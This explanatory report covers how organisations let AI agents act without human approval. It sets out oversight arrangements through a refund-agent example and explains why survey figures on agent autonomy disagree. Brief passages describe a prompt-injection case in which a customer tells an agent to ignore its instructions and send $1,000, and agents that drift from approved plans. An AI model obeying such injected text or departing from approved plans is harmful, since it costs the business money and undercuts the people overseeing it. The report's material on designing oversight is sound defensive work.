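# When people let AI agents decide without human approval, and how oversight changes as adoption matures

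## What it means for an agent to decide without human intervention

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also uses tools to take actions, such as sending a message, buying something, deleting a file or running code. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with software that carries out the steps the model chooses. People who deploy an agent must decide which steps a person approves, and when. Some approve every step, while others let the agent run and review the results afterwards or not at all.

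Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots because the model does not control how the work proceeds. For oversight, the tools a system can use matter more than whether it is called an agent, because a wrong payment does harm immediately, while a wrong sentence does harm only when somebody acts on it.

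### Recommending a refund and paying one

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work suited to agents because it requires judgement and involves exceptions. The shop's agent can read customers' messages, look up orders and the returns policy, write replies, and call a payment tool that refunds a customer's card. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The agent finds the order, checks the date against the policy and concludes that the shop owes her a refund.

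If the agent puts that conclusion in a note to an employee, who then pays, it has recommended a decision, whereas if it calls the payment tool itself, it has made one. CMSWire's *When AI agents can act, permission rules are the new guardrails*, an article in the customer-service trade press, makes the same distinction, saying that an agent fit to recommend a refund is not necessarily fit to release the money. But if the employee pays whatever the note recommends, she makes the decision only formally, and her involvement has no practical effect.

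In UK data-protection law, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision about a person as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Draft guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what counts as meaningful. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer must be involved while the outcome can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and weigh the relevant facts. Having designed the system does not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO's report on recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*, contrasts real influence over a decision before it applies with rubber-stamping.

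The legal rules cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit or a benefit, so they presumably don't cover a kettle refund. The test is still useful. An agent decides without human intervention when its action takes effect before any person has had a real chance to examine and change it.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the tools and permissions it has, from its autonomy, how far it chooses its own course. Either can be limited without the other. The shop could cap the payment tool at small sums and let the agent use it freely, or leave the tool uncapped and have an employee approve every payment. Both set-ups are cautious, but a survey question about "autonomous agents" would probably count only the first. According to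 Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to make an agent's level of autonomy a deliberate design choice and to set approval thresholds in proportion to the risk.

### The review arrangements

Engineers have graded human control over machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment to the levels of driving automation. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues rank five roles for the user in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025): operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Scales like these give a whole system one grade, but a refund agent may have one level of human control for looking up orders and another for paying refunds, so it helps to consider each task separately.

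Under **per-action approval**, an employee must accept each refund before the money moves. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works. The developer marks the payment tool as needing approval. When the agent calls the tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it, and saves the state of the run. The run resumes from that state after the employee accepts or rejects the refund, even if that is much later.

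The employee can therefore prevent a wrong payment entirely if she spots it, which depends on what she sees. IMDA recommends a short request that makes the risk plain rather than long logs. It describes how Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains a complicated command and its side effects in ordinary language before asking the user to approve it.

If the shop requires human approval only for payments, the agent can refuse a refund without approval. If it wrongly tells the customer that she has missed the deadline for returns, no employee sees the mistake.

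Under per-action approval, people can also end up reviewing fewer actions over time. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a pattern of action once and later actions that match it go through without a new request. If the employee ticks "always allow" for damaged kitchenware, she has approved a rule, and refunds under that rule go out without her seeing them. CodeBuddy partly addresses this by requiring fresh approval for a command that looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed others like it.

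Under **plan approval**, the employee accepts a course of action once and the agent then carries it out. If forty customers complain about the same batch of kettles, the agent might propose to refund everyone who has sent a photograph, ask the others for one, and reject claims about kettles from other batches. The employee sees the rule before it affects any customer, so she can stop it if it is bad. IMDA suggests letting reviewers edit a plan, which can be more productive than only approving or rejecting it. However, she will not see the agent misapply a good rule, for instance by accepting a photograph of somebody else's kettle, and IMDA warns that agents sometimes drift from an earlier plan.

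Under **monitoring with interruption**, the agent pays without asking while an employee watches and can stop it. In the most hands-off version, the observer described by Feng and colleagues can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. Whether the switch prevents harm depends on how long the action takes. An observer has time to stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting a database, but if a refund goes through in a second, stopping the agent can only prevent later refunds.

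An **automated reviewer** is a second model or program that allows or blocks each action in place of the employee. It can check every refund before the money is sent. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a customer tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send $1,000, and a set of filters examines the message before any refund function runs.

Whether an automated check prevents anything depends on its timing and placement. OpenAI's toolkit can hold the agent back until a check finishes or run the two at the same time, which is faster but lets the agent start work on a request that the check then rejects. The toolkit's checks on incoming messages run only for the first agent in a chain, so if a reception agent passes the customer to a refund agent, the reliable place for a check is on the payment tool itself. A refund that only a program has checked is still a decision without human intervention,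 however good the program is.

**Escalation** means that the agent or its reviewer passes a case to a person because it meets a set condition. OpenAI recommends escalating after repeated failure, such as when the agent still cannot work out what a customer wants after several attempts, and for high-risk actions, such as large refunds. IMDA adds unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves. The employee sees an escalated case before anything happens and can prevent harm in it, but does not see the other cases. A threshold on the amount will never catch wrong refunds that are small, even if there are many of them, and a trigger that relies on the agent's own doubt fails when the agent is confident but wrong. For riskier actions, IMDA advises building limits into the tools, where the agent cannot bypass them, as well as in the agent's instructions.

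In **sampled review**, an employee checks a random share of the agent's refund decisions after they have taken effect. This is too late to prevent harm in those cases, though the shop can sometimes repair it. Paying a customer whom the agent wrongly refused is easier than recovering money from one it wrongly paid. Because the sample is random, the shop can estimate how often the agent errs, which it can't do from complaints alone, and then correct the agent's instructions for later cases.

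When there is no review, nobody checks the agent's decisions unless a customer objects. In the UK, a person subject to a significant, solely automated decision has a right to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome, but only after the decision has been made. Complaints are also more likely to reveal wrongful refusals than overpayments, because customers who are overpaid have little reason to complain.

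People use "human in the loop" for several of these arrangements, and the two UK regulators illustrate how much the meaning can vary. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses to have a human in the loop. In its worked example of a refund agent, this amounts to someone with suitable experience regularly reviewing the agent's exchanges with customers. The CMA does not ask for approval before each refund, and it holds the business responsible for the agent's conduct just as it would for an employee's. For significant decisions, the ICO says that ad hoc spot-checks are not enough, because the decisions that aren't checked have had no human involvement. A manager whose staff read a sample of transcripts each week could truthfully tell a survey that there is a human in the loop, even though no one checked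 any of the agent's refunds before they were issued.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is a stated willingness to let an agent act, and reliance is actually letting it act. Reliability, in its simplest sense, is how often the agent is right. If the shop's manager tells a researcher that she is comfortable with the refund agent, the researcher has recorded trust. The share of refunds that go out without approval measures reliance. To measure reliability, someone has to establish the correct decision in a set of cases and count how often the agent made it.

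People's trust in an agent, its permission to act, how well it performs and how often people accept its decisions can vary independently. An employee with two hundred requests in her queue may distrust the agent and still click "accept" on every one. Her manager may trust it completely but have no authority to let it pay. The agent may handle claims for cracked kettles very well and those involving the extended returns period the shop introduced last week very badly, but people's trust in it won't change until someone checks its decisions.

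Past success makes the separation easier to overlook. In *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners describes automation bias as a tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably before. Even a genuine record of success does not cover the kinds of cases the agent has not yet handled.

IMDA suggests two signs that reviewers have stopped reviewing: they rarely reject or change what the agent proposes, and they respond very quickly. Both are worth tracking, but neither is conclusive. An employee who overrides one refund in a thousand may not be paying attention, or she may be supervising an agent that errs only once in a thousand refunds. Telling these cases apart requires an independent check of the refunds she accepted.

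*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts financial agents into five tiers of autonomy and defines reliability as performance and containment under stated conditions over a stated interval. In its scheme, a failed safety floor outweighs good average performance. A refund agent that handled nearly every request correctly would still fail if a clever message could make it empty the shop's account.

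Even reliance is hard to learn about by asking people. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about automated recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some individual users also misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Survey answers about oversight therefore show what respondents believe happens, which may differ from what does happen.

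### How studies measure adoption maturity

Adoption maturity means how far an organisation or user has gone in using agents. Researchers measure it in at least five ways.

| Measure | What the researcher records | Unit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated readiness | A respondent's own rating of the organisation | An organisation, through one person's eyes | The gap between confidence and competence |
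| Stage of deployment | Whether agents are in trial, in live use or in use across the business | An organisation or a single agent | What the agent has power to do |
| Controls in place | Approval rules, logs, audits, named owners | An organisation | Whether anyone follows the rules |
| Sessions of use | How many times a person has used the agent | An individual | The people who gave up early |
| Share of a population using AI | Users as a fraction of a country or occupation | A population | What any particular user does |

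Several of these measures partly determine the results they are used to explain. If a study defines maturity by controls, its finding that mature organisations oversee their agents more closely partly restates the definition. With self-rated readiness, one person usually supplies both the rating and the opinion about trust, so an optimist raises both, and the two will correlate even if nothing in the organisation connects them. Counting sessions doesn't rely on opinion, but approval may fall with experience either because people change their habits or because wary users stop using the agent and drop out of the data. With population shares, a country may have many people who use AI and many who trust it, without the heavy users being the ones who trust it.

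Whether a user counts as experienced or mature depends on what is measured. An employee with five hundred sessions at a company with no written approval rules would count as experienced in a study of usage logs, but her employer would count as immature in a survey of controls. If the log study found that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, and the survey found that mature organisations have more approval rules, both could be right, but their average would not describe any user or organisation.

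The outcomes are also hard to pool. "Forty per cent without approval" might mean forty per cent of firms that permit it for some task, or forty per cent of the actions their agents took. A single firm that handles an enormous number of refunds could change the second figure a lot but barely affect the first. Readers can still compare the direction of findings across studies if each finding is reported with its own measure of maturity and its own unit.

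## Surveys of how much organisations let agents decide, and why the figures disagree

In recent surveys of large companies, the share that let AI act without human approval ranged from a tenth to two-thirds. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT-services company, reported 10% (TCS, 2026). The consultancy Avanade found more than half, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. Kyndryl, which runs other firms' IT infrastructure, reported 66% in its *2026 People Readiness Report* (2026).

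Two other companies asked about attitudes. Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software, found that 77% of organisations hesitate to let AI make operational decisions without approval, according to Lagonsin's *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (2026). The analytics company SAS found that 66% of decision-makers trust AI agents, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026).

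| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries; results November 2026 | The enterprise lets agents execute decisions without human approval "across multiple functions or business areas" | 10% |
| Avanade with the research firm Vanson Bourne, in Help Net Security | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Their teams' AI acts within set rules without routine review, or completes entire processes that no person approves | 54–59%, depending on the kind of AI |
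| Kyndryl with Edelman Intelligence | 1,100 senior leaders in eight countries; March and April 2026 | The organisation lets AI read and write in core systems of record "fully autonomously, without approval from a person" | 66% |
| Kyndryl, same survey | The same leaders | They personally "completely trust" AI systems that decide or act without oversight from people | 25% |
| Riverbed, in Lagonsin | 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries; results October 2026 | The organisation is hesitant to let AI make operational decisions without human approval | 77% |
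| SAS, in Semafor | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries; results September 2026 | They trust agentic AI | 66% |

### How 10% and more than half can both be right

The wording of the questions explains much more of the gap between the TCS and Avanade figures than chance does. With random samples of these sizes, each figure would have a margin of error of less than two percentage points.

Suppose the online shop from the previous section lets its agent pay small refunds without asking, and an employee approves everything else its AI does. The manager could truthfully tell Avanade that the shop's AI acts within defined rules without routine review. She would have to tell TCS that agents do not decide across multiple functions, because refunds are a single function. If the agent records each refund in the order database, she could also tell Kyndryl that AI writes to a core system without approval.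 She would be among Riverbed's 77% if she did not want an agent reconfiguring the shop's servers unsupervised.

The phrase "across multiple functions or business areas" probably lowers the TCS figure a great deal, because few companies have agents working in several functions. Deccan Herald reports that an early 2026 study by the accounting firm KPMG found only 11% of companies scaling agents across functions and coordinating them across workflows. A company outside that group would struggle to meet TCS's description, however freely it lets an agent act. TCS's headline omits the phrase, as does the summary in Gadgets Magazine's *Executives like AI's productivity boost, but few trust it to act* (2026). Without the phrase, the 10% looks like the share of companies that let agents act without approval anywhere in the business.

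Other narrow questions produce low figures. HFS Research (2026) surveyed 505 executives at very large companies and found that 7% operate with high autonomy in critical workflows. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) found that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, though a company can do this in just one department.

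Avanade's question covers five kinds of AI, several of which are not agents in the sense used here. Robotic process automation, for example, is software that repeats a fixed series of steps, such as copying invoice details from one system to another. Companies buy it so that nobody has to approve each step, and were doing so long before language models existed. It scored 56%, as did predictive analytics and natural language processing. Conversational AI and virtual agents scored highest at 59%, and standalone tools that write text or code scored lowest at 54%. This five-point range is oddly narrow for such different tools. Respondents may have given a general impression of their company's AI rather than considering each kind separately.

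The Avanade figure also combines two claims, that a system acts without routine review and that it finishes a whole process without approval. The first claim is weaker, because such a system may still pass unusual cases to a person or have a sample of its decisions checked later, while a system that finishes a whole process unapproved may have no such check. The combined figure would be the same even if nearly everyone it counts meant the weaker claim.

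A few surveys count decisions rather than organisations. Dynatrace, another monitoring-software company, surveyed 919 leaders responsible for agentic AI in November and December 2025. It reports that people verify 69% of agentic AI decisions, a figure presumably based on the leaders' own estimates. This does not show how many companies let agents act alone, because a company that checks every contract but none of its far more numerous refunds verifies only a small share of its decisions.

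Journalists sometimes accidentally change what a figure measures. Riverbed's respondents said their organisations had automated 19% of their IT operations on average. ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* reported this as one in five organisations running automated IT operations.

### Permission, trust and hesitation

Kyndryl's two figures look contradictory, since 66% of organisations let AI write to core systems without approval but only 25% of leaders completely trust AI that acts without oversight. Ismail Amla, a senior vice-president at Kyndryl, calls the messages on trust "muddled" in *AI's second act is upon us* (2026).

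These answers can still be consistent. The 66% describes what an organisation permits, while the trust question was about how much respondents *personally* trust such systems. The 25% includes only those who chose "completely", so it leaves out an executive who trusts a system a good deal and accepts some risk because the work is useful. Write access to a core system can also mean anything from correcting a customer's phone number to changing a supplier's bank details, and the 66% does not show which kind of change the organisations had in mind or how often AI makes one.

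SAS also reports 66%, but for the share of decision-makers who trust agentic AI. About three-quarters trust generative AI more broadly. SAS's 66% is much higher than Kyndryl's 25%, probably in part because Kyndryl's figure counts only complete trust. Nearly 90% of SAS's respondents also said that agents play some decision-making role in their organisations. If both SAS figures cover the whole sample, more than a fifth of respondents don't trust agentic AI but work somewhere that gives agents such a role.

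Riverbed asked about hesitation, which is weaker than refusal because a company that hesitates over an agent may still switch it on months later. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) nevertheless has a headline in which 77% "require" human approval, which overstates what Riverbed measured.

A survey of the same field by the network company Cisco seems to contradict Riverbed's, but the two disagree much less when the questions compared are more alike. In Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), 80% of respondents are comfortable with "high or full" autonomy on production networks, the ones a business depends on day to day. But their conditions include approval gates and a way to override the agent, so "high" autonomy evidently still lets a person say no. Only 24% endorse full autonomy with no human oversight, which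 is close to the 23% in Riverbed's survey who did not report hesitation, though the samples differ and the match may be luck. Cisco's preview reports 1,396 respondents, while ITmedia's *ネットワーク運用、AIにどこまで任せる？*, a Japanese article on the full study, reports 1,000 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees.

### Leaders and technical specialists

The people who run AI systems are generally more cautious about them than the people in charge. In Riverbed's survey, 42% of all respondents were highly confident in their organisation's AI governance, but only 36% of technical specialists were. The gap between specialists and everyone else is wider than this, because the 42% includes the specialists. If they made up a third of the sample, 45% of the other respondents would be highly confident. Specialists also favour supervision more than business and IT leaders do, according to Help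 Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*. ITPro reports that only 17% of specialists expect fully autonomous agents to be a large part of how their employer operates in the next few years.

Leaders and specialists even disagree about what AI already does. The cybersecurity company Darktrace asked respondents how much autonomy AI has in their security operations centres, the teams that detect and respond to attacks. Overall, 14% said AI can act independently, and 70% said it can act with human approval. Among executives, 18% said it can act independently. Darktrace suggests that leaders overestimate what their organisations have deployed. This is plausible, but the four-point difference is small, and the executives may work at different companies from the other respondents.

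Specialists may be more cautious because they see more of what goes wrong. Help Net Security notes that leaders rate their organisation's data more highly than do the specialists who work with it every day. Specialists may also be cautious because they have to repair the damage when an agent breaks something. But they are not more worried than leaders about everything. In the same survey, leaders put the most weight on security and compliance, while specialists were more likely to complain about fragmented tools.

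Trust does not fall steadily with seniority either. Accenture found that 53% of employees would trust an agent to complete tasks from start to finish, about twice the share of leaders in Kyndryl's survey who completely trust AI to act without oversight. The employees were probably thinking of their own tasks, whereas Kyndryl asked leaders about AI in their whole organisation.

TCS and Kyndryl surveyed senior people, so the two surveys' figures are too high if leaders do overestimate agents' autonomy. But leaders can also miss autonomy that exists, as the UK data-protection regulator's interviews with employers suggested, so it is unclear whether the figures are more likely to be too high or too low.

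### The conditions respondents name

Respondents give agents more freedom when mistakes would do little harm. In a 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 6% fully trusted them with core business processes (Fortune, 2025). In Riverbed's results, 45% named the risk of disrupting operations as a top challenge.

SAS's respondents most often overrode an AI's decision because it had not explained well enough how it reached its answer. They cited this more than twice as often as the output being wrong. An employee who has to answer for the result and sees "refund refused" with no reason can't tell whether the agent misread the date or applied a policy she has forgotten, so she may overrule a correct decision to be safe. But a convincing explanation could also lead her to accept a wrong decision.

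Security ranks first among concerns in several surveys. TCS's respondents ranked security, risk and governance as the leading influence on how and where they deploy AI, ahead of cost and speed. In Riverbed's survey, 55% named security and compliance as a top challenge, and 39% named lack of trust in AI decisions.

In Riverbed's survey, 51% of respondents said they lack enough oversight of how well and how reliably their agents perform. A company in that position has little basis for deciding which approvals it could drop. Only 17% said they had a unified view across networks, applications, devices and cloud services, though 96% said visibility across them is important for AI-driven IT. The 96% figure is not very informative, since hardly anyone would call visibility unimportant.

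The last condition is clear ownership of decisions. In Avanade's survey, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. IBM reports that 68% of executives say AI adoption has slowed because decision rights and escalation paths are unclear, and 45% of Dynatrace's respondents find it difficult to define when an agent may act without approval.

These lists show what respondents say holds them back, but removing those obstacles may not change their behaviour. A manager who names security today might name something else once her company has fixed its security problems. The sponsors also have an interest in the answers. Riverbed, for example, sells software that provides visibility, and its marketing chief presented the results alongside a claim that Riverbed is helping customers close the gaps. Sponsors normally choose which obstacles appear on the questionnaire, so the order of the answers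 is weaker evidence than the recurrence of similar concerns across surveys from companies selling different things.

### Reliability and working controls

None of the headline figures measures how often agents are right. A company that lets an agent write to its customer database would count towards Kyndryl's 66% whether it does so because the agent is excellent or because nobody has looked at what the agent writes.

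SAS's question about overrides comes closest to measuring how well the agents performed, but the answers don't give an error rate. People overrode some decisions because they could not follow the reasoning, and those decisions may have been correct. They also could not override errors they did not notice.

The surveys are just as limited on controls. Kyndryl found that 33% of organisations have fully implemented clear policies on which decisions AI may not make alone, so at least half of the 66% that let AI write to core systems without approval have no such policy fully in place. But a policy may go unenforced, and a company without one may have strict limits built into its tools, so these figures do not show which organisations are safer.

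In Avanade's survey, 87% of respondents said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Help Net Security also reports that 87% want faster authorisation to stay competitive, so "better" may mean stricter to some respondents and quicker to others. Among companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. These reports are evidence that controls sometimes fail, but they don't show how often, because a company would answer yes whether it had one incident in a million agent actions or one in ten.

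## Surveys comparing advanced adopters with laggards

Companies with strong controls over their agents are more willing than others to let the agents act without approval. The clearest evidence comes from the Trust in Agentic AI survey by EY, an accounting and consulting firm. Between 17 July and 19 August 2026, EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders (1,606 top executives and 148 senior government officials), all at organisations that already use agents.

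EY separated out the organisations that say they can monitor activity, detect errors and recover from them across most or all of their agents. Only 6% of respondents reported this combination, which EY calls an "agentic chain of control". To qualify, the online shop from the earlier sections would need to watch refunds as they go out, notice the wrong ones and be able to get the money back.

| What respondents reported | With the chain of control | Without it | Gap |
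|---|---|---|---|
| They trust agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval | 54% | 33% | 21 points |
| They trust agents to act on regulatory filings without prior approval | 46% | 24% | 22 points |
| Time or cost savings on tasks are among agents' most valuable outcomes | 64% | 39% | 25 points |
| They stopped every incorrect action before it took effect (only those reporting an incorrect action) | 77% | 62% | 15 points |

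The 6% group contains only about 105 people. In a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 54% of 105 people, the margin is 9.5 percentage points, so the true share could be from about 44% to 64%. For 33% of the other 1,649, it is just over two points. The 21-point gap on financial transactions is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anything from 11 to 31 points. Executive surveys are seldom random samples, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

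Leaders in EY's sample whose organisations report the chain of control are more likely to trust agents with financial transactions, but they are a small group. About 57 of them would let an agent move money without prior approval, compared with about 544 leaders in the rest of the sample. Roughly nine in ten of the leaders who trust agents this way therefore work at organisations that don't report the chain of control.

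Across both groups, about 34% trust agents to act on financial transactions without approval, but only 21% of organisations so far let agents initiate such transactions.

### Incidents and the ability to stop them

In EY's survey, 99% of respondents reported an agent problem or near miss in the past 12 months that required intervention or repair. The figure includes wrong actions that the organisation blocked before they had any effect. EY did not measure severity, so a duplicate refund that a spending limit blocked counts the same as a leak of customers' card details.

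McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports a far lower figure than EY's 99%. Only about 8% of the roughly 500 organisations it surveyed in December 2025 and January 2026 reported AI-related incidents. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording, since a manager who would mention the blocked refund to EY as a near miss might not call it an incident. EY also surveyed only organisations that use agents, half a year later. Because nearly every organisation answered yes to EY's question, the answers can't be used to tell careful companies from careless ones.

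Many organisations would struggle to intervene in time. In EY's survey, 65% said they can immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52% said they monitor most or all of their agents live. Only 6% have the full chain of control, which combines monitoring with dependable ways to detect errors and recover from them. If live monitoring counts towards that chain, most organisations that have it must lack at least one of the other two parts. An employee watching a live list of refunds, for example, can do little if she can't tell which ones are wrong.

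Sixty-two percent of respondents said capable human judgement covers most or all of their agents, but only 23% said they apply it consistently to every agent. EY's criteria for effective oversight are attention, information, capability, authority with accountability, and a tested process for exceptions. A chief executive can confirm some of these, such as whether a reviewer has authority to reject a refund, but is poorly placed to know whether the reviewer is paying attention.

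The difference in containment, 77% against 62%, is EY's closest measure of whether controls work. It may understate their effect. A company that cannot detect errors may sincerely report stopping every one because it does not know that some went through. Better detection finds more errors, which gives a company more chances to report that one got past. However, stopping every error is easier for a company whose agents do very little, and EY did not report how much work each group's agents handle.

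### Readiness without full trust

*From the Edge to the Core*, the July 2025 Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey in which only 6% fully trusted agents with core business processes, sorts companies by readiness. Its 603 respondents were *Harvard Business Review* audience members involved in their organisation's technology decisions. They rated their organisation's technology infrastructure, data and systems, cybersecurity, and risk and governance controls as fully, partially or not at all ready. The researchers combined these ratings into a score and labelled 27% of organisations leaders, 50% followers and 24% laggards.

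The cut-off for a leader is fairly low, at 2.25 on a scale that ends at 3. If the score is a plain average of ratings from 1 to 3, a company that is fully ready in one area and partially ready in the other three reaches it. Only 12% of all respondents called their risk and governance controls fully ready, so more than half of the leaders must lack fully ready controls.

Harvard Business Review Analytic Services does not split its trust question by readiness, but its totals imply that at least three-quarters of leaders, the readiest companies in the survey, do not fully trust agents with core processes. Six per cent of the 603 respondents, or about 36 people, reported full trust, and about 163 respondents worked at leaders. Even if all 36 worked at leaders, they would make up only 22% of that group.

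Leaders are much more enthusiastic, though, with 47% strongly agreeing that their organisation sees the benefits of agents as outweighing the risks, compared with 11% of laggards. Leaders also report cost savings more often, at 43%, compared with 29% of followers and 20% of laggards. About the same share of leaders (42%) and followers (41%) report productivity improvements, compared with 33% of laggards. If readiness itself produced the benefits, the productivity gap between leaders and followers would probably be larger.

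### Trust by stage of deployment

Capgemini, an IT-services and consulting company, surveyed 1,500 executives in April 2025 for its research institute's report *Rise of agentic AI* (2025). The executives rated their overall trust in AI agents from 1 to 7. The rating was 5 or more at 37% of organisations still exploring agents, 44% of those running pilots and 47% of those implementing agents.

Capgemini calls this a strong correlation, which seems too strong a term for a ten-point difference. With about 210 organisations implementing agents and about 915 exploring or preparing, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The three-point gap between pilots and implementation could easily be chance. More than half of the implementers still did not rate their trust above the midpoint.

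Over the same period, trust in full autonomy fell. In a mid-2024 Capgemini survey of 1,031 executives, 43% agreed that "we can trust a fully autonomous AI agent for enterprise use". In April 2025, 27% did. (The report's text gives 22% in one place, but its chart and summary give 27%.) Executives also became less willing to trust an agent to analyse data or send a professional email for them. Capgemini's *Six in 10 organizations expect AI to be an active team member* describes a separate survey of 1,100 executives from May 2025, in which 71% could not fully trust autonomous agents. That result is consistent with the April figure.

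Trust in AI agents fell as adoption grew, and the Capgemini Research Institute suggests that experience with agents caused the decline. But in the same report, the organisations with the most experience trust agents most, the opposite of what we would expect if experience reduced trust. ITPro's *IT leaders don't trust AI agents yet* concludes instead that trust grows as organisations move from exploration to implementation. Capgemini did not follow any organisation from one stage to the next, so its data cannot confirm either explanation.

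Both results can be true, because the stage comparison concerns trust in agents generally, while the statement that lost support concerns fully autonomous agents. An executive whose company uses a refund agent may come to trust it with small refunds and, having seen its mistakes, become surer that it should not run the whole returns department. The 2024 figures come from a survey on generative AI, whereas everyone in the 2025 sample had started to explore agentic AI, according to the method note from Sogeti, part of the Capgemini group. Some of the fall in support may also come from asking people who had thought harder about the question.

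A later survey found that companies' comfort with letting AI agents access and act on sensitive data dips partway through adoption. HFS Research's *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, a 2026 study with the IT-services company Infosys, covers 505 very large companies, grouped into four stages.

| Stage | Share of companies | Comfortable | Selective | Cautious or very uncomfortable |
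|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 41% | 7% | 63% | 29% |
| Emerging | 39% | 2% | 50% | 48% |
| Scaling | 14% | 38% | 43% | 20% |
| Pioneering | 6% | 59% | 34% | 7% |

HFS Research defines the stages partly by trust. It describes exploring companies as having "deep discomfort or lack of trust in AI systems" and pioneers as having high confidence in autonomous decision-making. The high figure for pioneers is therefore unsurprising, and it comes from only about 30 companies. The rise in caution from the first stage to the second is more informative, because the definitions suggest caution should fall. Emerging companies use agents in some live work, but their governance is often only reactive, and 44% are still debating who owns the agents' results. Perhaps they have found reasons to worry but have not yet built the means to deal with them.

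### Countries where more people delegate

EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports that 16% of members of the public surveyed across 23 markets had used AI that acts for them without human intervention in the past six months. Eleven per cent had let AI manage finances and banking tasks, 10% had used an agent to buy products, and 9% had ridden in a self-driving vehicle.

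EY sorts the markets into three groups. In the eight "Pioneer" markets, 24% of people had used autonomous AI, compared with 13% in "Transitional" markets and 11% in "Lagging" ones. Significant training or education about AI was also more common in Pioneer markets, at 36%, compared with 19% in Transitional markets and 15% in Lagging ones. EY treats experience as what sets the Pioneers apart, although the groups differ much less in the proportion of people using AI for anything, which was 94% in Pioneer markets, 82% in Transitional ones and 77% in Lagging ones.

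EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) lists the Pioneers as India, mainland China, Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and South Korea. EY surveyed 18,152 people, with quotas for age, gender and location. It cautions that the results for three of the Pioneers (India, mainland China and Brazil) and for Japan represent only people with internet access. People who are online are presumably more likely to use AI than people who are offline, so the survey probably exaggerates how far ahead the three Pioneers are.

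People's preferences depend on the task. EY described ten situations and asked whether people would want AI to act alone, assist, or stay out of it. Acting alone was most popular for redeeming discounts and loyalty offers (36%), resolving customer-service or billing problems (34%), and running a home security system that locks doors and notifies the authorities (30%). Fewer people wanted it for buying household items online (19%) or making financial investment decisions (14%). In all ten situations, more people wanted AI to assist than to act alone.

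People were more willing to let AI run a security system than buy washing powder, even though a mistaken call to the police can cause more trouble than an unwanted packet, so the size of the possible loss does not fully explain the ranking. People may accept autonomy when a delay would defeat the purpose, as with a burglary, or when they have no wish to make the choice themselves, as with a discount code. EY did not ask for reasons, so this is a guess.

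Even in a country where people delegate more, the most frequent users of AI may not be the most comfortable with it. According to ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*, only 14% of people in the British results were comfortable with fully autonomous AI, and the most frequent users, particularly educated office workers, were the most concerned. This could be because regular users see more errors, or because office workers both use AI at work and fear for their jobs. A country's position in EY's ranking is therefore weak evidence of how experience with AI affects an individual.

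### Less review, or a different kind

Organisations can let an agent act without prior approval and still review its work. By definition, EY's 6% group monitors most or all of its agents. These organisations are more willing than others to drop prior approval, and better able to watch an agent at work and fix its mistakes. For the shop, acting on that willingness would mean no longer approving each refund and using the time to look for wrong ones. EY did not ask how many approvals the organisations had removed.

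Advanced companies are also more likely to train people to oversee agents. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services found that 54% of readiness leaders are training employees in oversight, compared with 46% of followers and 29% of laggards. This suggests that companies doing the training expect people to keep overseeing agents.

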